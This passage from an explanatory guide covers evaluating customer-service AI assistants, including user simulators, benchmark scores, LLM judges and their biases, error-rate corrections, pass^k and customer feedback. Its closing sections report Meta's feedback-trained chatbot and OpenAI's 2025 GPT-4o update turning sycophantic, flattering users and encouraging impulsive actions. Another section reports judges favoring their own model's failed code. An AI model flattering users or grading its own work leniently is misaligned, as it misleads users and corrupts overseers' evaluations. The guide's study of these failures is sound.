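The simulated customer was also more consistent because the phone's state determined what the customer could report. The telecom simulator had an error rate of 16% and a critical error rate of 6%, compared with 40% and 12% in the older retail cases. OpenRouter reports that its simulator sometimes ends a conversation too early, reveals its hidden instructions, or keeps a stuck agent going until the run reaches its 200-step limit. Deployers should check failed runs for such errors before changing their assistants.

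Scores on these tests vary widely by subject. Besides OpenRouter's airline results, LLM Stats' *Tau2 Retail* ranks 23 models on the retail cases. Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark* covers a newer test in which the agent must search a large collection of bank documents. Sierra's *τ-voice* reports results for phone assistants tested with simulated callers who interrupt.

| Test | Best listed score | Model | Source |
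|---|---|---|---|
| Retail | 91.9% | Claude Opus 4.6 | LLM Stats |
| Airline | 80.0% | GPT-5.1 | OpenRouter, November 20, 2026 |
| Voice | 67% | Grok Voice Think Fast 1.0 | Sierra, April 2026 |
| Banking | 51.3% | Qwen3.8 Max | Artificial Analysis |

The banking score is about twice the best result when the test came out in March 2026. Sierra's *τ³-Bench* reports that the best model then succeeded on about 25% of cases, and on only 40% when it received exactly the documents it needed. Agents therefore had trouble applying the policies as well as finding them.

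The airline ranking is a poor guide for choosing a model. Thirty-nine entries score between 75% and 80%, and the order changes from month to month. On October 29, OpenRouter ranked Claude Fable 5 first, at 79.9%, with GPT-5.1 at 77.1%. GPT-6 Astra scored 68.0%, although it had tied for first in a broader index from Artificial Analysis. OpenRouter uses the test mainly to compare providers that serve the same model. The shop would learn more from running two or three candidate models on its own cases.

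### How far simulated customers differ from real ones

Two studies from 2026 replaced the simulated customers in τ-bench with people. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) gave the same 165 retail and airline tasks to 451 people and 31 simulators. The agent, GPT-5.2 in every case, succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people. It did better with most general-purpose simulators, reaching 77.8% with the most favorable one. A deployer relying on that simulator would have expected about three failures for every five that occurred with people.

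Most simulators made the agent's job easier than people did. Short messages made up 29% of people's turns but only 1% of those from GPT-4o, one of the simulators. GPT-4o was polite in 49% of its turns, compared with 15% for people. A simulator might open with a full name, an email address and an order number, while a person might only mention needing help with a return. People complained more openly, while simulators tended to politely try another approach.

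Using a stronger model as the simulator did not reliably help. Zhou and colleagues combined their measurements into an index from 0 to 100. The best simulator scored 76.0, while one group of people compared with another scored 92.7. Four models trained to imitate users or human behavior scored lower than the best simulator. In a trial on 50 tasks, a prompt based on the study's findings made some of the simulator's habits more lifelike, but its overall score fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

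The choice of simulator can also change the result. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) kept GPT-4o as the agent and changed only the model that played the customer. The agent succeeded on 67.0% of retail tasks with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer and 75.9% with Sonnet 4.5. If the shop upgraded its simulator and its assistant in the same week, it could easily credit the assistant with an improvement that came from the simulator.

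The same researchers recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria for 18 of the retail tasks. They chose three tasks at each of six difficulty levels, ranging from tasks the agent had failed in all five simulated runs to tasks it had always completed. Its average success rate on these tasks was therefore 50% in simulation, and it was close to that with American participants, at 45.2%. The differences were larger at some difficulty levels. On the tasks the agent had always failed in simulation, it succeeded 30.8% of the time with people. On those with a simulated success rate of 60%, it succeeded only 39.0% of the time.

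Part of this pattern probably comes from how the researchers chose the tasks. An agent with a true success rate of 20% on a task will fail five times in a row about a third of the time, so some of the "impossible" tasks may just have had unlucky runs. Such unlucky runs don't explain the differences between groups of people. The agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with speakers of African American Vernacular English. Among participants aged 55 and over, the rates were 52.1% and 33.4%, though the second figure comes from only 22 people. The simulator was also a worse guide to how the agent would do with speakers of African American Vernacular English. Averaged over the difficulty levels, the agent's success rates with the simulator differed from its rates with these speakers by 20 points, compared with 12 for speakers of Standard American English.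 A shop that tests with one style of simulated customer could miss that its assistant serves some customers much worse than others.

The people in both studies were playing a part, and someone who has really lost $38 may be less patient. The agents were also older models, so the exact differences may not hold for current ones. Researchers are still trying to make simulators more realistic. *CUEing User Simulators* (2026) compares its simulated customers with 483 of the human conversations from Zhou and colleagues' study.

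Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulators for broad comparisons and then having people complete a smaller set of easy and hard tasks from each subject area. If version B of the shop's assistant does better than version A with simulated customers but worse with people, the shop should keep version A. A deployer that trains its simulator on real conversations, as Lyft did, should keep some conversations out of the training data and use them to check the simulator.

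A failure in a test with a simulated customer needs less confirmation than a pass. If the simulated customer followed its instructions and the assistant refunded an $80 kettle without approval, the shop has a fault to fix, even if the customer was unnaturally polite.

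## Grading the answers

The shop may have several hundred test conversations to grade after every change. It can use code, a judge or its own staff. Code is cheap to run and consistent, but it can only check criteria that somebody can state exactly. Staff can assess almost anything, but they are slow and they miss things.

### Text checks, account checks, judges and people

The simplest grader is a text assertion, a line of code that passes or fails a reply according to the characters in it. When Ana Reyes asks to return the kettle her brother gave her, the shop can require the reply to contain "November 2", the day the return period ended. It can also forbid "$38", the price she isn't supposed to learn. Text assertions work well for links, order numbers and banned phrases, but they only match exact text. Requiring "November 2" would fail a reply that gave the date as "the second of November",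 and banning "promise" would fail "I can't promise you a refund". hamel.dev recommends trying each rule on examples that should pass and examples that should fail, which would expose both mistakes.

Code can also check the steps in a trace, such as whether the assistant looked up the order before answering. *Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents* (Kohl, Kruse and colleagues, 2026) describes how engineers at BMW and Amazon Web Services do this. They sometimes replace the model with a mock, which returns a reply written in advance. The shop could use a mock that always requests an $80 refund and check that its refund tool rejects the request. The result is repeatable because the test doesn't use the real model, but for the same reason it cannot show how often the real model would request such a refund.

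For money and account changes, the best evidence is usually the final state of the database. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), a benchmark of 507 business tasks, passes an agent only if it makes all the required changes and no incorrect extra ones. In Ana's case, the database should show a handoff and no refund. A check on tool calls can fail an assistant for a harmless extra step, so the shop should use such checks only for steps that matter in themselves, such as confirming who the customer is before discussing an order.

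Neither kind of check can detect whether the assistant led Ana to expect an exception, so the shop needs a judge with a written criterion, such as "fail if the assistant suggests that the human agent will approve the return". hamel.dev recommends pass or fail over a score from 1 to 5, because people disagree about the difference between a 3 and a 4 and tend to choose the middle score. It also recommends using a separate judge for each kind of failure and giving each judge only the parts of the trace it needs. An expert has to label 100 to 200 conversations per judge. A few go into the judge's prompt as examples, and the rest are split about equally between a set for improving the prompt and a set held out until the final check.

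A judge is of little use if its criteria leave out the failures that matter. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied an assistant that takes orders for a Singapore coffee brand. The automatic quality check failed none of 100 test conversations, in which human review confirmed 23 distinct defects. In a set of 220 conversations, the judge noted a suspected bug in 125, and 114 of those notes concerned the cart or the step where the customer confirms the order. But it could score only intent, brand voice and personalization, so it marked 113 of the 114 as brand-voice problems. The check that could block a release did not use these scores and depended only on crashes and fixed assertions. Much of the failure therefore came from how the company had connected the judge, which a better model would not have fixed.

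Human reviewers can notice problems that nobody wrote a criterion for and settle cases where the policy is unclear, but they also overlook things. When two people independently read 80 of the coffee conversations, one flagged 15 and the other 9. In seven of their eight disagreements, one had caught a real defect that the other missed. hamel.dev recommends that most small and medium-sized companies make one expert the final authority, which prevents conflicting labels but doesn't catch defects that the expert overlooks.

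### Agreement and Cohen's kappa

The two reviewers agreed on 72 of the 80 conversations, or 90%. In 64 of those 72, neither had found a defect. When failures are rare, two graders who flagged conversations at random would also agree most of the time, so raw agreement can look impressive while meaning little. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

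Chance agreement is how often the graders would agree if each flagged conversations at random, at their own usual rate. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

Suppose a support agent and a judge at the shop grade the same 100 conversations:

| | Judge passes | Judge fails |
|---|---|---|
| Agent passes | 89 | 5 |
| Agent fails | 5 | 1 |

They agree on 90 conversations. Each passes 94% and fails 6%, so chance agreement is 0.94 × 0.94 + 0.06 × 0.06 = 0.8872. Kappa is (0.90 − 0.8872) / (1 − 0.8872) = 0.11. The judge missed five of the six failures. If it had passed everything, raw agreement would have risen to 94% and kappa would have fallen to 0. The coffee reviewers also agreed 90% of the time, but eight of their flags matched, and their kappa was 0.61.

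Kappa does not show which way a judge errs. A judge that misses bad refunds can have the same kappa as one that raises false alarms, though the first is far more dangerous to the shop. The shop also needs the judge's sensitivity (the share of real failures it flags) and specificity (the share of good conversations it passes).

Published agreement figures deserve some suspicion too. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges on MT-Bench, a public set of paired answers compared by experts. For every judge, raw agreement was 34 to 41 points higher than kappa, which corrects for chance agreement. The best judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had 85% agreement and a kappa of 0.51. Chance probably explains only part of this gap, because 85% agreement on two equally common verdicts would give a kappa of about 0.70. The raw figure leaves out pairs that the experts called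 ties, which are likely the hardest to judge.

### Nubank's five evaluators

Nubank, a bank with more than 100 million users, built judges for an assistant that answers questions about card deliveries. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) describes five of these judges, called evaluators in the paper. Three operations analysts labelled each case and explained their decisions in writing, and the majority label counted as correct.

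The team then used a program called GEPA to rewrite the judges' prompts. GPT-4.1-mini graded the cases, and GPT-5.1 proposed new wording based on the grading mistakes and the analysts' explanations. After about 500 rounds, the team tested the final prompt on the 30% of cases it had held out.

| What the evaluator checks | Labelled cases | Always guessing the commoner label | Hand-written prompt | Rewritten prompt |
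|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failure to reissue a card | 888 | 51.1% | 77.8% | 82.0% |
| Collecting the customer's address | 90 | 77.8% | 68.9% | 88.9% |
| Checking delivery data | 816 | 56.6% | 58.1% | 73.0% |
| Concise replies | 246 | 51.1% | 74.0% | 76.9% |
| Complete resolution | 90 | Not given | Not given | Not given |

The address evaluator is an example of what the rewriting changed. Its hand-written prompt had about 12 lines and instructed the judge to check that the assistant had collected a full address. The judge wrongly failed conversations in which nobody needed a new card, and others in which the customer had confirmed the address on file. Under the rewritten prompt, which has about 80 lines, the judge first checks whether the customer needs a replacement, whether Nubank will post a physical card, and whether the card is going to the same address. The judge then checks that the assistant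 asked for every part of the address, plus a detail such as an apartment number. Much of this is ordinary policy that an experienced employee would know, so a deployer could write some of it down without an optimizer.

With the hand-written prompt, this evaluator was 69% accurate. A rule that always gives the more common label would be 78% accurate, because 78% of cases have that label, yet it could never tell a good conversation from a bad one. An accuracy of 69% therefore means little here. Sensitivity and specificity would have been more informative, but Gupta and colleagues report neither.

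The improvement to 88.9% also depends on very few cases. Thirty percent of 90 is 27, so the rewritten prompt got about 24 right, while always choosing the more common label would get 21. A 95% confidence interval for 24 out of 27 runs from roughly 72% to 96%. The paper's reported interval of ±0.00 measures only how much the score varied across five runs on the same 27 cases, so it doesn't show how the judge would do on new ones. The gains on card reissues and delivery data come from much larger sets and are more convincing, although the delivery-data evaluator still gets more than a quarter of its cases wrong.

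Gupta and colleagues also compared seven models as judges of card reissues. With the hand-written prompt, kappa between GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini was 0 because the smaller model gave every case the same label. That seems inconsistent with the 77.8% accuracy in the table, which the paper reports for GPT-4.1-mini with a hand-written prompt on almost evenly split cases. With the rewritten prompt, kappa rose to 0.745 for that pair and reached 0.950 for GPT-5 and o3. A clear prompt evidently makes models apply the same rule, but the rule may still be wrong. All seven models came from OpenAI, so the comparison cannot support the paper's claim that scores are stable across vendors.

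The study's most useful result for a deployer is that lower failure rates on the evaluators went with higher customer satisfaction. Nubank initially released versions V1 to V10 to 1% of traffic and compared them with V0, a basic assistant that could only search help pages and transfer customers to a person. It measured satisfaction with a survey score based on whether customers would recommend the service. In V8 and V10, the average failure rate was 20 to 25 points lower than in V0, and satisfaction was about 37 points higher. V6 barely improved on either measure.

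This is encouraging, but Nubank also used the evaluators to help decide which versions went live. It excluded versions with unpromising scores, so we can't tell from the chart whether customers would have liked some of them. The versions also built on each other. Later ones could track deliveries and reissue cards, which would please customers and reduce failures whether or not the evaluators measured anything subtle. Satisfaction could also have risen because the assistant handed its hardest cases to people, but the share of customers it served without a human rose by 29 points, which counts against that explanation.

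Results from Nubank's other assistants suggest that improvements in testing are a poor guide to gains in customer satisfaction. Its debt assistant gained 40 points in satisfaction while evaluator failures fell by only 3.5 points. Its credit-limit assistant cut two kinds of failure by 15 and 11 points but gained only 4.5 points in satisfaction. These assistants had different evaluators and starting points, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. Still, a shop that cut its failures by 10 points could not use them to predict how much its customers' satisfaction would rise.

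### Known judge biases

Random mistakes by a judge partly cancel out over many conversations, but a consistent bias does not. In *Beyond Consensus* (2025), models checked feedback on 366 incorrect programs by high-school students. They accepted more than 96% of the valid feedback but caught less than 25% of the invalid feedback. A judge with this bias would approve nearly all of the shop's answers, including most of the bad ones.

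Newer models with detailed criteria do much better, though some are too strict. *Legal Research Bench* (2026) compared judges with legal experts. Claude and Gemini judges wrongly failed more than three items for each one they wrongly passed, while GPT-5.4 made the two errors nearly equally often. GPT-5.4 and Gemini both agreed with the experts at a kappa of about 0.72. In *SkillForgeBench* (2026), GPT-5.5 disagreed with people on about 3.5% of 941 decisions, for a kappa of 0.90. A shop with equally specific criteria could hope for similar results, but it still has to measure its own judge's accuracy.

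Judges can also favor answers written by their own model. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) tested this in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, using criteria that code could verify, such as whether a program passed a test. GPT-5 was 20 times as likely to mark a failed test as passed when it had written the program itself as when an unrelated model had. Its verdicts on these tests were 97% correct, so the ratio may be this large because GPT-5 very rarely made this mistake on other models' programs. The effect was smaller on instruction-following tasks, where it was statistically clear for only two of the 12 judges. A majority vote of five judges from different model families reduced the bias but did not remove it.

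The evidence on using the same model as assistant and judge is mixed. In *Legal Research Bench*, each judge agreed least with experts on answers from its own provider's models. According to hamel.dev, using the same model for both is usually fine as long as the judge matches human labels on held-out cases. That seems reasonable for tracking one assistant, but it is riskier when the shop is choosing between two models and one of them is also the judge.

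Judges can favor an answer because of its formatting. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, gave five judges pairs of answers with the same content, one in plain prose and the other with headings and lists. Four of the five strongly preferred the formatted version. On a sample of 30 pairs, those four chose it 73% to 97% of the time, compared with 57% for two human reviewers. A shop that used such a judge to compare two prompts might pick the one that produces more bullet points, which could look bad in a text message.

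Whether AI judges appear to favor longer answers depends on how researchers test them. When Soumik padded answers without adding anything useful, Llama 3.3 and two Gemini models preferred the longer versions, Claude Sonnet 4 slightly preferred the shorter ones, and GPT-4o was nearly neutral. Norman and colleagues found almost no link between length and verdict in any of their 21 judges, but they used ordinary pairs of answers, in which length and quality vary together.

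When a judge compares two answers, their order can also affect the verdict. Norman and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Flash favored one position by 12.5 percentage points, while Gemini 2.5 Pro showed almost no such bias. Flash was also highly consistent when it regraded the same pair, so repeating a test would not have revealed the problem. The usual remedy is to show each pair in both orders and count a tie if the verdict changes. Soumik added detailed criteria and step-by-step reasoning to this remedy, and the combination raised Claude Sonnet 4's agreement with people by 11.5 points. Order doesn't matter when the judge grades one conversation at a time, as most of the shop's judges would.

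### Correcting a failure rate for judge error

Suppose a judge has a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95, the figures hamel.dev uses as an example. In a sample of 1,000 of the shop's conversations, 40 contain a real failure. The judge flags 32 of these, along with 5% of the 960 good conversations, or 48 false alarms. The shop sees 80 flags and concludes that its failure rate is 8%, twice the true figure.

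If the shop knows how often the judge errs, it can work backwards:

true rate = (observed + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Here the formula gives (0.08 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.03 / 0.75 = 4%. At 200,000 conversations a month, the correction reduces the estimate from 16,000 failures to 8,000. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the formula in 1978 for medical screening tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends it for LLM judges and shows that the direction of the error depends on the true rate. This judge overstates failure rates below 20% and understates those above it. A deployer with a good assistant will therefore tend to overestimate its failure rate, unless the judge raises very few false alarms.

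The correction depends on accurate estimates of sensitivity and specificity. If the judge's specificity were 0.97, the same 8% would imply a true rate of 6.5%, and if it were 0.93, the true rate would be 1.4%. Suppose the shop measured the judge on 50 good and 50 bad conversations and then had it grade 1,000 others. Lee and colleagues' variance formula gives a margin of about 8 points either way on the 4% estimate, which makes the estimate nearly useless. Almost all of that uncertainty comes from having only 50 good conversations. With 1,000 good conversations, the margin would shrink to about 3 points.

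Labelling 1,000 good conversations takes a lot of work. When failures are rare, the shop can instead have its staff read every conversation the judge flags. They would find 32 real failures among the 80 flagged, and dividing 32 by the sensitivity of 0.80 gives the true total of 40. The shop then needs a good estimate only of sensitivity, though it still has to find enough real failures to measure that.

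The formula fails when sensitivity and specificity add up to 1, because it then divides by zero. A judge like that flags good and bad conversations at the same rate, so its flags carry no information. When the sum is just above 1, small errors in the inputs cause large changes in the estimate. The formula can also give impossible results. If the judge with 0.95 specificity flagged only 3% of conversations, the estimated failure rate would be −2.7%. This can happen by chance in a small sample, or because the judge's specificity has changed.

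In the coffee study, the check flagged nothing in a batch where people confirmed 23 defects. Zhang and colleagues point out that no formula can recover the true failure rate from an observed rate of 0%.

Reusing a judge's error rates is also risky. Lee and colleagues show that the correction still works when the proportion of good and bad answers changes, as long as the judge's mistakes depend only on whether an answer is correct. Changing the assistant can break that condition. Suppose version A fails 4% of the time and version B fails 3%, but B's friendlier tone reduces the judge's specificity from 0.95 to 0.93. The judge would flag 8% of A's conversations and 9.2% of B's. If the shop corrected both with A's error rates, it would estimate failure rates of 4% for A and 5.6% for B and reject the better version.

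Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found such a reversal in real data from two models answering the same biology questions. For one judge, sensitivity plus specificity minus 1 was 0.38 on one model's answers and 0.09 on the other's. Fiedler recommends measuring the judge separately on each model before sharing a correction between them. Few deployers will want to do this for every small prompt change, but it seems worthwhile when replacing the model. Researchers sometimes have to skip it too. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applied the correction with a GPT-5.4 judge and assumed that the judge's error rates carried over to a kind of comparison missing from the labelled set, an assumption the paper calls plausible but untested.

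### Repeated runs and pass^k

Even a perfect grader assesses only one run at a time. A case that fails 10% of the time has a 59% chance of passing five runs in a row (0.9⁵). *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) argues that published results too often come from a single run.

The standard measure of consistency is pass^k, the chance that all k runs of a case pass. Sierra's τ-bench introduced it for customer service agents. It is easy to confuse with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k runs passes, which is always at least as high. Pass@k makes sense for a programmer who can generate ten solutions and keep the one that works, but a customer asking about a refund usually sees only one answer, so a correct answer in another run doesn't help them.

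The average pass^k over a test set can distinguish two problems that look the same in a single run. One assistant might have a 90% chance of passing each case, while another always passes 90 cases out of 100 and always fails the other ten. Both average 90% on one run, but over five runs the first has a pass^5 of 59% and the second still has 90%. The second assistant probably has a few specific faults, such as a missing rule, that the shop can find and fix. The first is unreliable on every case, so the shop may need a different model or stricter checks in its tools.

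To estimate pass^k, a tester runs each case n times, counts c passes, and calculates what share of all possible groups of k runs contains only passes:

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. *AgentWorld* (2026) gives the example of eight passes in ten runs. Only one of the 45 possible groups of eight contains no failure, so the estimate of pass^8 is 2.2%. The paper describes this as a 2.2% chance that eight users in a row have a good experience, but if the assistant's true success rate is 80%, that chance is 0.8⁸, or 17%. The formula's estimates are correct on average over many cases but very rough for a single case, especially when k is close to n. *One Success Isn't Reliability* runs each task 20 times, which makes the estimate less rough.

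A case that passes five runs out of five may still fail sometimes. The usual formula gives a standard error of zero for such a result, but *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) notes that this does not establish a true success rate of 100%. More runs reduce the uncertainty and can be cheap. At Red Hat's estimate of 3 cents a conversation, five runs of a 200-case set would cost the shop about $30, not counting any human review.

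Repeated runs also pick up the judge's own inconsistency. Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, had four judges compare the same pairs of answers ten times, with the model version fixed and the randomness setting at zero. The share of verdicts that flipped ranged from 0.13% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to nearly 10% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. For Gemini 2.5 Pro it was about 5% overall and about 40% on the items where its verdict changed at least once. Most of this averaged out in the overall rankings, but pass^k is much more sensitive to it because one wrong verdict can change the result for the whole series. If a judge wrongly fails 5% of good replies at random, an assistant that never makes a mistake will still appear to fail at least one of five runs 23% of the time. Before looking for an intermittent fault in the assistant, the shop should have the judge grade the failed conversation again.

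## What customer feedback reveals and what it misses

Judges and code check an assistant against criteria the shop wrote. Customers also react to problems the shop never thought to check for, and once the assistant is in service, their reactions are the easiest evidence to collect. But most customers give no feedback, and those who do may be rating the kettle or the return policy rather than the assistant.

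### The signals customers give

| Signal | What it measures | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs up or down | Whether the customer liked one reply | Few people press either button, and a pleasant wrong answer can earn a thumbs up |
| Satisfaction survey | How the customer felt about the whole contact | The score also reflects the product, the policy and who chose to answer |
| Complaint | A problem the customer noticed and thought worth reporting | It may arrive weeks later, or reach another department |
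| Request for a person | The customer's wish to leave the assistant | Some customers ask before the assistant has done anything |
| Rephrased question | Whether the last reply missed the point | The customer may be correcting their own mistake |
| Abandoned chat | When the customer stopped writing | Customers leave when they have an answer and also when they give up |
| Repeat contact | Whether the customer came back within a set time | The second contact may be about something else, and some customers give up for good |

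A request for a person means different things at different points in a conversation. *Customers Are Ditching Companies That Force Them to Talk to an AI* (Tangermann, 2026) reports on a poll of 1,001 US adults in which more than half admitted trying to get around chatbots. Parloa, which sells AI agents, commissioned the poll. A customer who types "agent" in the first message hasn't judged the assistant yet, but one who types it after four replies probably has, so the shop should count these requests separately.

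Surveys measure how customers feel, which can differ from whether their problem was solved. Hong and Potteiger (2026), in *Dimensionality in Satisfaction Ratings*, had GPT-4.1 estimate customers' satisfaction from support conversations at a consumer-goods company. They then read the 83 chats in which the estimate and the customer's own rating differed by at least two points on a five-point scale. In 29 of these, the customer gave a much higher rating than the model estimated, even though the chat had not solved the problem. One customer was missing part of an order and gave a 5 after the assistant only took down the details. Another customer called the support "very helpful" but gave a 1, explaining that they "just wanted to press something".

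### Explicit and implicit feedback

Explicit feedback, such as a thumbs up, is rare. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 0.1% of replies from Meta's AI chatbot receive a heart. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (2026) cites an estimate that 1% to 3% of users give a thumbs up or down. It also cites research suggesting that frequent requests for feedback can make users less satisfied, so the shop can't simply ask more often.

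Implicit feedback is what a company infers from customers' messages and behavior. In *Reading Between the Lines*, Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025) compared it with explicit feedback in a coding assistant used inside Google. They sampled 372 developers who had used the assistant more than ten times and examined nine weeks of their conversations, about 36,000 turns. The developers had pressed a thumbs button on 0.6% of turns. Using a language model, the researchers found positive or negative sentiment in about 8%, mostly negative, as in "this doesn't work, fix it now!!!!"

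The model's labels matched those of two human raters 75% of the time overall and 85% of the time for negative messages. At first it often mislabeled pasted error messages as anger, so the researchers added a step to remove them. Developers with more negative messages were slightly less likely to use the assistant the following month (a correlation of 0.15). A shop's customers may write differently from Google engineers, who use the same assistant every day.

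Rephrased questions and corrections are harder to detect than anger. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) labelled every user message after the first in 109 conversations with general chatbots. In later turns, more than half of the messages contained feedback, usually negative. The share is high partly because they counted requests for missing details as negative feedback. GPT-4o-mini detected only 36% of the messages that contained feedback, and 39% of the messages it flagged contained none. A newer model would probably do better.

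Even an imperfect detector can help the shop decide which conversations to read first. Nam and colleagues recommend using sentiment this way rather than as a complete measure of quality, because a user can be annoyed by a correct answer or pleased with a wrong one.

### Who answers the survey

Suppose 90% of the shop's customers are happy with the assistant and 10% are not. One in five unhappy customers answers the survey, compared with one in 25 happy ones.

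| | Customers a month | Share who answer | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happy | 180,000 | 4% | 7,200 |
| Unhappy | 20,000 | 20% | 4,000 |
| Total | 200,000 | 5.6% | 11,200 |

Of the 11,200 answers, 36% come from unhappy customers, more than three times their true share. The usual margin of error would be less than one point, because it covers only chance variation, not differences in who responds. Surveying ten times as many customers would narrow the margin further but leave the estimate at 36%.

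The size of the error depends on how much more often unhappy customers respond, here five times as often. If *d* is the true share of unhappy customers and *k* is this ratio, then:

reported share = *dk* / (*dk* + 1 − *d*)

With *d* = 0.10 and *k* = 5, this gives 0.5 / 1.4, or 36%. The shop could calculate *d* from the survey result if it knew *k*, but it can't learn *k* from the survey alone. Without any assumption about the customers who didn't answer, the shop can conclude from the 11,200 answers only that between 2% and 96% of customers are unhappy.

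Changes to a survey can also create misleading trends. If the shop shortens its survey to a single tap, the response rate among happy customers might rise from 4% to 12% while the rate among unhappy customers stays the same. The reported share of unhappy customers would then fall from 36% to 16% with no change in the assistant.

Customer ratings can also overrepresent satisfied customers. Hong and Potteiger studied 8,880 support sessions over 30 days, of which only 6% had a customer rating. GPT-4.1's estimates of satisfaction averaged 3.62 out of 5 for the rated sessions and 2.91 for the others, so satisfied customers seem to have left ratings more often. The exact gap is uncertain because the researchers, who work for the analytics company Dimension Labs, could check the estimates only for rated sessions. At least 432 of the 537 rated sessions were chats, while the full set included phone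 calls, so part of the gap may be a difference between chat and phone.

A common remedy for uneven response rates is to weight answers so that each group of customers counts in proportion to its size. If Spanish speakers rarely respond, for example, each of their answers counts for more. *How many federal employees are not satisfied?* (2025) explains that this can fail, or even add bias, when satisfaction itself affects who responds. It proposes estimating the bias from a model of how quickly people respond. Most shops would find it simpler to read a random sample of all conversations, including those the customer didn't rate.

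### The wrong answer that nobody reports

Customers can rate an answer highly before they find out it is wrong. Suppose a customer asks whether she can return a kettle after 45 days, and the assistant says yes and gets a thumbs up. Six weeks later the shop refuses the return, but the conversation is still logged as a success. Jake Moffatt likewise had no reason to complain about Air Canada's chatbot until the airline refused him the reduced fare.

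Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, tried to measure how often users give no sign that a chatbot has failed. They had Claude Opus 4.6 label 100,000 ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. It found failures in 63% of them, and in 79% of those failures the user gave no sign that anything was wrong. "Confidence traps", in which the chatbot confidently gives a wrong answer and the user accepts it, were among the most common.

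The 79% overstates how often users stay silent when they could have objected. In nearly two-thirds of the conversations, the user wrote only one message and so never reacted to the answer. Among longer conversations, 50% of failures came without any sign. The labels are also uncertain because a model produced them, and Potts and Sudhof checked that model mainly by comparing it with another model.

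The researchers also had four newer models answer 2,000 of the old questions. The failure rate fell from 42% to under 10%, and most of the remaining failures were still invisible. The finding about invisible failures shows little about today's users, because no users replied to the new answers.

Users' own ratings support the same conclusion. In *MonitrLLM* (2026), conversations with factual errors had an average rating of 3.57, compared with 2.80 when the model misunderstood the request and 4.54 when nothing went wrong. The study suggests that users only partly noticed the factual errors. This is at most weak evidence, because only seven conversations had such errors.

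People care about accuracy once they know about it. In the experiment reported in *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), participants learned whether a chatbot's answer had been correct. Their average willingness to use it again was 3.58 after a correct answer and 1.76 after a wrong one. But the customers who most need to know that an answer is wrong may be the least likely to find out. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), participants who trusted chatbots more were less likely to find the right answer when a chatbot was wrong.

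Customers who discover a mistake may also stop using the assistant and so stop rating it. *Customers are not forgiving of chatbots after a negative experience* (Gibson, 2026) reports a Gartner survey of 3,566 customers, in which only 27% would try a chatbot again after a bad experience. An assistant's average rating could therefore rise because the customers it failed have left.

Some customers like a wrong answer because it benefits them. Liu and colleagues found that users often praised chatbots for answering requests the chatbots should have refused. A customer who talks the shop's assistant into an undeserved $50 refund has good reason to press thumbs up. Ana Reyes may press thumbs down when the assistant correctly tells her that her return is a day late.

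### OpenAI's sycophantic update

Rewarding an assistant for pleasing users may make it too eager to please. Han and colleagues trained a model to predict which replies would receive a heart from users, and used its predictions as one of several rewards in training Meta's chatbot. In a test with at least a million user prompts per version, the version that gave this reward the most weight received 28% more hearts than the original. It also scored lower on helpfulness and safety. Too much of this training produced repetitive goodbyes such as "Bye! Sending Love!" because users often leave a heart at the end of a conversation. The predictor also tended to give low scores to correct refusals.

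OpenAI had a similar problem in public in April 2025, when an update made GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, sycophantic. The model flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says it also validated doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including better use of memory and fresher data. It also added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT as a reward in training. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check, and that the user feedback probably made the shift toward sycophancy worse. OpenAI did not establish that the feedback was the sole cause.

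Before release, the update generally did well on OpenAI's offline evaluations, which are run without real users. In a small A/B test, in which some users got the new model and others kept the old one, users seemed to like the new one. Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model's behavior "felt" slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style. Their hands-on testing did not explicitly cover sycophancy, and no test required for release measured it. OpenAI weighed the testers' doubts against the good results and released the update.

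The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the system prompt late that night to reduce the harm, then began restoring the previous model on Monday, which took about 24 hours. It later called the release "the wrong call". In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its shorter first statement, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

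OpenAI has since promised to test for sycophancy before releases and to let concerns about behavior block a launch even when the metrics look good. The programmer Simon Willison (2025), in a post also titled *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was trusting automated tests and A/B results over the testers' judgment.

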